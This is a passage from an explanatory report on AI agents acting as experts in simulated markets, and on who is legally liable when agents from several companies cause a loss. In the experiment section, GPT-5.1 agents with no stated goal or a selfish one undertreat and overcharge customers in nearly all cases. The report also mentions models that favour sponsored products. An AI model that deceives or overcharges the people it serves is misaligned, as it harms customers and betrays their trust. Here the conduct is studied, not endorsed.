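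The experts first posted a price for each treatment. They could then cheat by giving the minor treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the major one for a small problem (overtreatment), or charging for the major treatment after giving the minor one (overcharging).

Erlei and Meub ran the market under three sets of rules. In one, experts faced no restrictions. Under *verifiability*, customers could see which treatment they had received, so overcharging was impossible. Under *liability*, experts had to solve the problem. Erlei and Meub either gave the experts no goal or told them to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness towards the customer, or to maximise their combined earnings with the customer.

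In 600 markets that lasted a single round, 50 for each combination, the customers bought as follows.

| Experts' goal | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | No customers | All | All |
| Own earnings | No customers | No customers | All |
| Fairness | No customers | No customers | All |
| Combined earnings | Nearly all | All | All |

Only liability brought in every customer regardless of the experts' goal. Experts with no goal or a selfish one still overcharged under liability, but every problem got solved, so the overcharging only moved money from customers to experts.

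The customers chose experts on the wrong basis. Under verifiability, the selfish experts charged about $5 for the minor treatment and $9 for the major one. They would have made a $3 profit on either, so they had no reason to cheat, but nobody bought from them. All the customers went to the experts with no stated goal, who charged about $4 and $7. These experts earned $2 on the minor treatment and only $1 on the major one, and they planned to give everyone the minor treatment. A customer could expect to make $1 on average from such a deal, less than the $1.60 for not buying.

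Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds each for every combination. They left out liability, since it had already solved the problem, and added reputation. In half the combinations, experts kept the same label throughout, so a customer could recognise one that had cheated it. In the others, the labels changed every round.

Prices fell and most customers soon took part, but reputation had small and mixed effects on cheating. It sometimes changed earnings a lot, but in no consistent direction. With selfish experts and no rules, the four customers together earned $160 over the 16 rounds when they couldn't recognise the experts and only $55 when they could. Staying out would have earned them $102. With experts that had no stated goal, reputation raised the customers' earnings from $103 to $184.

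Erlei and Meub compare these results with an experiment on people that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011. Its design was nearly the same, except that human experts also received $1.60 if they stayed out. The table covers markets without verifiability or liability. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

| Experts | Undertreatment, no reputation | Undertreatment, with reputation | Efficiency, no reputation | Efficiency, with reputation |
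|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 100% | 100% | 50% | 19% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1, combined earnings | 6% | 3% | 87% | 85% |

The experts' instructions made far more difference than reputation. The agents' markets were usually more efficient than the human markets, partly because lower prices attracted buyers. Without reputation, verifiability raised efficiency from 13% to 34% among people but lowered it from 47% to 9% among agents with no stated goal.

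Reputation had a fair chance to work here, because customers saw their earnings after each round and could tell when a treatment had failed. When the labels were fixed, they also knew whom to avoid, but they still mostly bought from whoever was cheap. Ratings won't make suppliers behave better if buyers ignore them, so a clinic that wants ratings to matter should probably instruct its agent to drop suppliers that have failed it.

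These results come from one model, and newer ones may bargain more shrewdly. The reputation was also private, so customers couldn't warn one another. With a public record, a cheating expert might have lost all four customers at once. Everyone also knew which round was last, which in theory removes the incentive to protect a reputation. But people in the earlier experiment knew this too, and they still cheated somewhat less when customers could recognise them.

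Instructing an expert agent to be fair seems to substitute effectively for reputation, but only if the agent's deployer chooses to include that instruction. A deployer that wants to make money would leave it out. With no rules and no reputation, experts with no stated goal earned about $2.04 a round, while those told to be fair lost 1 cent and those told to maximise combined earnings lost 82 cents.

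Under verifiability the order changed, and fair experts earned the most whether or not customers could recognise them. Without reputation, they earned 85 cents a round, compared with 69 cents for experts with no stated goal and 54 cents for selfish ones. If real markets work the same way, B's deployer could get more honest answers by insisting on seeing the supplier's listing along with C's number, because C's deployer would then make more money by telling C to look the number up.

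## Who is legally liable when agents of several companies are involved

Every customer entered Erlei and Meub's simulated markets under liability because the simulation enforced it automatically, but the clinic would have to persuade a court that a particular firm owes it $32,400. Legal arguments about AI agents usually start from the rules for people who accept a job and delegate part of it.

### The rule for human subagents

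A *legal agent* is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. This slightly simplifies the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Courts rely heavily on the Restatement, which summarises American agency law, though that law varies from state to state. A company is legally a person, so it can be a legal agent too.

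Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a legal agent that appoints a *subagent* to do part of the job it has accepted is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Suppose the clinic had hired a human buyer, who hired a researcher to find the case size. If the researcher is a subagent and carelessly answers 10, the buyer is liable to the clinic for the mistake, even if the buyer chose the researcher with care. This is stricter than the GMC's rule for doctors and closer to the position of a group auditor.

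The subagent also owes duties directly to the principal, so if the buyer had no money, the clinic could claim from the researcher. The clinic couldn't do this through link-by-link contract claims, because it has no contract with C's deployer.

An agent needs authority to appoint a subagent. UpCounsel's legal guide *Subagents* lists three sources of this authority: the principal's express permission, industry custom, and an emergency. A subagent appointed without authority may be unable to enforce any claim against the principal. Nobody asked the clinic for permission to use C, and the market for AI agents is probably too new to have settled customs.

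It is also doubtful whether someone who only looks up a fact is a subagent. If the researcher is only selling information, the buyer is still responsible for relying on an unchecked number, but the clinic loses its direct claim against the researcher under agency law.

### Whether the rule can cover software

Only a person can be a legal agent, so B and C themselves don't qualify. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Scholars disagree about how much of agency law is still useful for AI agents.

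In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) respond to calls to treat software agents like human ones. They use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to avoid and goals to meet, rather than applying it directly, which they think is a mistake. Their remedies include using the interfaces through which an agent reaches other systems to restrict what it does. They want developers to train agents in loyalty and in avoiding conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current computer science. They also want agents to explain their actions, in some cases early enough for the user to prevent a mistake.

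If B had explained its order before placing it, the clinic might have cancelled it. But a design specification doesn't determine who is liable when the design fails.

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents can't meet a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. On loyalty, it cites a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. On disclosure, it cites a finding that the computing an agent uses for the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs, so the agent can't reliably tell its principal the cost in advance.

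An earlier version of their paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, considered whether an AI agent could at least be a subagent of the company that provides it. It rejected the idea because the software can't be personally liable and can't always put the principal first, since its developer's instructions override the user's. The provider must therefore be the legal agent and take full responsibility. Three of the paper's examples resemble the agents in the glove order.

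| Example in *Agents Aren’t Agents* | Legal relationship | Closest match in the glove order |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the coding tool Cursor to update their own blog | None, because the software acts in the user's name | A, which the clinic runs itself |
| A fictional literary agency, LitAI, uses AI agents to pitch a writer's book | LitAI is the writer's legal agent | B, whose deployer accepted the purchase |
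| Someone asks ChatGPT to find the cheapest flights | None, because the software takes no action that affects anyone else | C, which only looked up a number |

On this reading, B's deployer is the clinic's legal agent and C's deployer only sells information. The later version is less definite and says no single company meets the legal test, because the firms that train, host and adapt a model share control of it with the user.

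The earlier answer works better for the gloves. B's deployer accepted the job and can choose B's model and suppliers even if it built neither, just as a builder who rents a crane is still the builder. A federal court in California took a similar approach in *Mobley v. Workday*. Dickinson Wright reports that the court let a job applicant proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells AI hiring tools, can be liable as the employer's agent. The alleged agent is the company, not its software.

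Even so, *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that contracts can modify a legal agent's duties, and that providers often use their terms of service to limit what users can claim.

Congress could impose duties by statute instead. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An earlier draft would have required agents with access to a user's email and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to a summary quoted in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The proposal aims to protect consumers, so it might do little for a clinic buying supplies.

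### Agency law and the glove order

The clinic has to deal with the supplier first, and it will probably have to pay the $36,000. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The $5,000 limit is unlikely to help the clinic, because the clinic gave it only to A and the supplier never saw it.

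The clinic can then claim against B's deployer, which is the clinic's legal agent. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that the chain of authority breaks when agents choose one another across companies, because no human chose the combination. This seems too strong, since a client who tells a buyer to "use whoever you need" has authorised people the client will never hear of. Authority is less clear if neither the clinic's instructions nor B's terms mention outside agents, because a court must then decide what the clinic implicitly allowed.

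Agency law can also hurt the principal. When a principal deals with others, the law generally treats it as knowing what its agent knows about the job (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Suppose B's memory contained an old invoice showing 100 boxes per case. The supplier might argue that the clinic therefore knew the case size and can't cancel the order by claiming it was a mistake. It is unclear whether B's deployer would be treated as knowing what was in a file that B never consulted.

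A related doctrine, *respondeat superior*, makes an employer liable for harm that employees cause within the scope of their work. Cheong and colleagues doubt that it fits AI agents, because courts often decide whether an act was within scope by looking at human failings such as drunkenness or personal motives. This is a serious problem when an agent hacks another company, but it matters much less for the gloves, because getting a quantity wrong is well within the scope of a buyer's job.

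Dickinson Wright says that treating an AI agent as a tool works against companies, because they can't blame the tool. They can't, but treating the agent as a tool may also help them. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful. If B is only a tool, however, and no contract settles the matter, the clinic may have to prove that B's deployer was itself careless in how it built or ran B.

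### Product liability when an agent chooses the parts

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. In the United States, it usually covers injuries and damage to other property, but not a buyer's purely financial loss. The surplus gloves caused only a financial loss, so the clinic would probably have no product liability claim.

Suppose instead that C told B the gloves contained no latex when they did, and a nurse at the clinic had a severe allergic reaction. The gloves were well made and correctly labelled. The nurse might argue that B was a defective purchasing system and that C was a defective component of it. Whoever assembles a product is generally liable for defects in the whole, while a component's maker is liable mainly if the component was defective or if the maker helped fit it into the product.

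Srinivasan points out that this doctrine assumes someone chose the components in advance. B chose C while the task was running, so a court would have to decide whether the developer of the agent in charge is the "assembler" of a product whose parts that developer never specified.

A court could reasonably hold B's deployer liable, because it let B use any agent it found when it could have restricted B to agents it had tested. Similarly, a restaurant that lets its chef buy from any market stall is still responsible for the meal.

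But the product is harder to identify. C ran on another company's computers and sent B one sentence, which looks more like advice than a part. Courts have begun to accept software as a product in some cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. That chatbot was one company's product, so the court didn't have to decide whether an answer from an outside agent could be a component.

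### Dividing the loss between several firms

When several parties cause the same harm, a court can hold each of them liable. In the glove order, the clinic would have to show what each firm did wrong and how that contributed to the loss. Its claim against C's deployer would be the weakest, because American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases between parties with no contract. An exception allows claims against people who carelessly supply false information for use in business, and it might cover C's answer.

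Suppose the clinic overcomes that obstacle and a court attributes 60% of the fault to B's deployer, 20% to C's deployer and 20% to the clinic for leaving out the ceiling. Under *proportional liability*, each firm pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the clinic can collect 80% of its losses from either firm, which must then try to recover the other firm's share.

| Rule | Clinic bears | B's deployer bears | C's deployer bears |
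|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $6,480 | $19,440 | $6,480 |
| Proportional, with B's deployer insolvent | $25,920 | $0 | $6,480 |
| Joint and several, with B's deployer insolvent | $6,480 | $0 | $25,920 |

Joint and several liability protects the clinic much better when B's deployer has no money. But C's deployer could then owe $25,920 for an answer that cost a few cents. Its $500 cap might not help, because only B's deployer agreed to it. C's deployer would have to charge far more or refuse to answer agents whose deployers it doesn't know. Refusing might be good, since it would push anonymous firms and firms with no money out of the chain.

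### Whether the law should require records

Srinivasan considers missing records the main problem. Without a record of what passed between the agents, she argues, a claimant can hardly show which one caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. She proposes requiring a log of every handoff that shows which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She also wants a verifiable identity for each agent and explicit rules for dividing liability between companies.

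The nurse's case supports this argument. The nurse has no contract with anyone in the chain and may never have heard of B or C. A court can order firms to hand over records, but only if the firms made them.

The clinic, by contrast, can claim from B's deployer without such records. Srinivasan's argument is therefore strongest when the injured person has no contract or the firm that accepted the job can't pay.

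Her proposal also links each agent to its developer, which could lead an investigator to the wrong company. Suppose C runs on a model from a large AI laboratory, but C's deployer told it to skip the supplier's listing to save money. The log should identify the deployer as well as the laboratory, because the deployer made that decision.

She also suggests that the law could presume the developer of the "orchestrating" agent is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. Firms would then keep records to protect themselves, which could achieve some of the same result as compulsory logs. But in the glove order it isn't obvious which agent is the orchestrator, because A started the chain but B chose C and placed the order. If the presumption fell on A's side, the clinic might have to explain a mistake made by firms it couldn't see.

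A presumption also has little effect on a shell company, which has nothing to lose by keeping no records. This is a good reason to make some records compulsory. An exemption for small exchanges, such as looking up a case size, would cover the message that cost the clinic $32,400. It would make more sense to require whoever deploys the agent that spends money, or takes another step that is hard to undo, to keep everything the agent relied on and the name of each source.

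### California's AB 316

A California law, AB 316, bars defendants that "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted and says it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the law doesn't specify which company can't use the defence that its AI acted on its own. The law's wording seems to answer this, because it covers every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. Neither B's deployer nor C's could use the defence.

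They could still blame each other. The law lets defendants bring evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, about the fault of other people or companies. B's deployer could say that C supplied the wrong number and that the clinic left out the ceiling. A summary of existing law by the California Senate Judiciary Committee suggests that the clinic's omission could reduce what it recovers. In California, people are responsible for harm they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured party's own carelessness caused it.

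AB 316 doesn't give the clinic a new claim or a formula for dividing the loss. In a letter on the University of San Diego (2025) website, the law's supporters likewise describe it as a clarification that even its opponents accepted in principle.

### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. Claimants must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

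The directive would not help the clinic, because only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and loss of personal data files. It could help the nurse with the latex allergy in several ways:

- The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product, if the component was part of the product with the latter's consent. Letting B call outside agents might count as consent.
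- If both firms are liable for the same harm, the nurse can collect the full amount from either.
- If the nurse presents a plausible case, a court can order the firms to disclose relevant evidence. If a firm refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.
- The firms can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to the nurse.

Cheong and colleagues cite the directive as an example of how the law can respond when one side has most of the information. But the directive doesn't resolve the main difficulty with C. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so C's deployer would argue that it supplied only an answer. The nurse would reply that the defect was in the software that produced the answer.

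The EU AI Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and doesn't itself set rules for compensating the clinic. It assigns different duties to the companies that provide AI systems and those that deploy them. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components. The agreement covers the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

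Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Buying gloves is unlikely to count as high-risk in any case. Where the duty applies, it is hard to meet when agents pick their suppliers during a task, because a company can't easily sign an agreement beforehand with a firm its agent hasn't yet chosen.

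### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced this bill on 1 October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. It was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so the bill's prospects are uncertain.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the main federal hacking law to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators or developers.

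This would fill a gap in existing hacking laws, which generally require someone to break in intentionally or knowingly. A company may not know that its agent is attacking anyone.

The glove order involved no hacking, so the bill would not help the clinic. If C had broken into the supplier's database to find the case size, C's deployer would presumably be the operator. B's deployer could also be liable for sending C the question, depending on how the bill's final text defines an operator and whether B's deployer knew what C was likely to do.

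Hawley's broader aim is to treat AI agents as products. In September 2025, he and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products for liability claims (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). That bill is more relevant to the nurse's case than the hacking bill.

### What suppliers put in their terms

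Many AI suppliers' contracts make customers pay for harm, even as legislators try to shift that liability to AI companies. Under Meta terms due to take effect on 30 October 2026, business customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of AI features, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Businesses that use Meta's AI agents to answer customers must also cover Meta's losses and legal fees if someone sues over what an agent does.

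Smaller suppliers use similar wording. Sanity's *AI Credits Terms of Service* (2026) make the subscriber solely responsible for verifying AI outputs and for anything it does based on them. OpenAI revised the terms of its ChatGPT Business Hub on 18 November 2026, hours after reporters asked about them. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, businesses still give up claims arising from their own AI agent on the service, but no longer give up claims in unrelated disputes with OpenAI.

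If C's deployer had used Sanity's wording instead of a $500 cap, B's deployer would probably recover nothing. If B's terms had the same wording, the clinic would bear the whole $32,400. The rule for subagents moves the loss away from the principal by making each party answer to the one that hired it. A chain of "solely responsible" clauses reverses this, leaving the loss with the principal, who knows least about how the agents work.

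Suppliers can defend these clauses, like C's $500 cap, on the grounds that the customer is often better placed to check an answer, such as a case size. That defence is weaker for hidden faults, because customers can't inspect the model for errors they have no reason to suspect. The *National Law Review* points out that Meta builds and controls the model, while the business that bears the consequences has the least insight into how it behaves.

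AB 316 doesn't seem to prevent any of this, because it removes a defence in court and has no rule about how companies divide losses by contract. But the clauses don't bind people who never agreed to them. If the nurse wins a claim against B's deployer, a "solely responsible" clause in the deployer's contract with a model supplier doesn't reduce what the deployer owes the nurse, though it may stop the deployer from recovering the money from the supplier.

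### The cases so far

No court appears to have decided a case about a loss caused by AI agents from several companies working in a chain. Srinivasan, writing in June 2026, treated such cases as ones courts had not yet faced.

The closest precedents concern one company's system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website gave a passenger wrong information, and the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answer. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline to what the chatbot had said. The clinic could use the same reasoning against B's deployer, although an American court need not follow a Canadian tribunal. The decision didn't address whether the airline could recover its loss from another company, so it doesn't help with the next link.

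Two pending lawsuits concern OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws, arguing that OpenAI can't escape the consequences by saying an AI did it. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, seeking, among other things, a court order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Both cases target the company behind the agents, so courts could decide them without settling how several deployers should share a loss.
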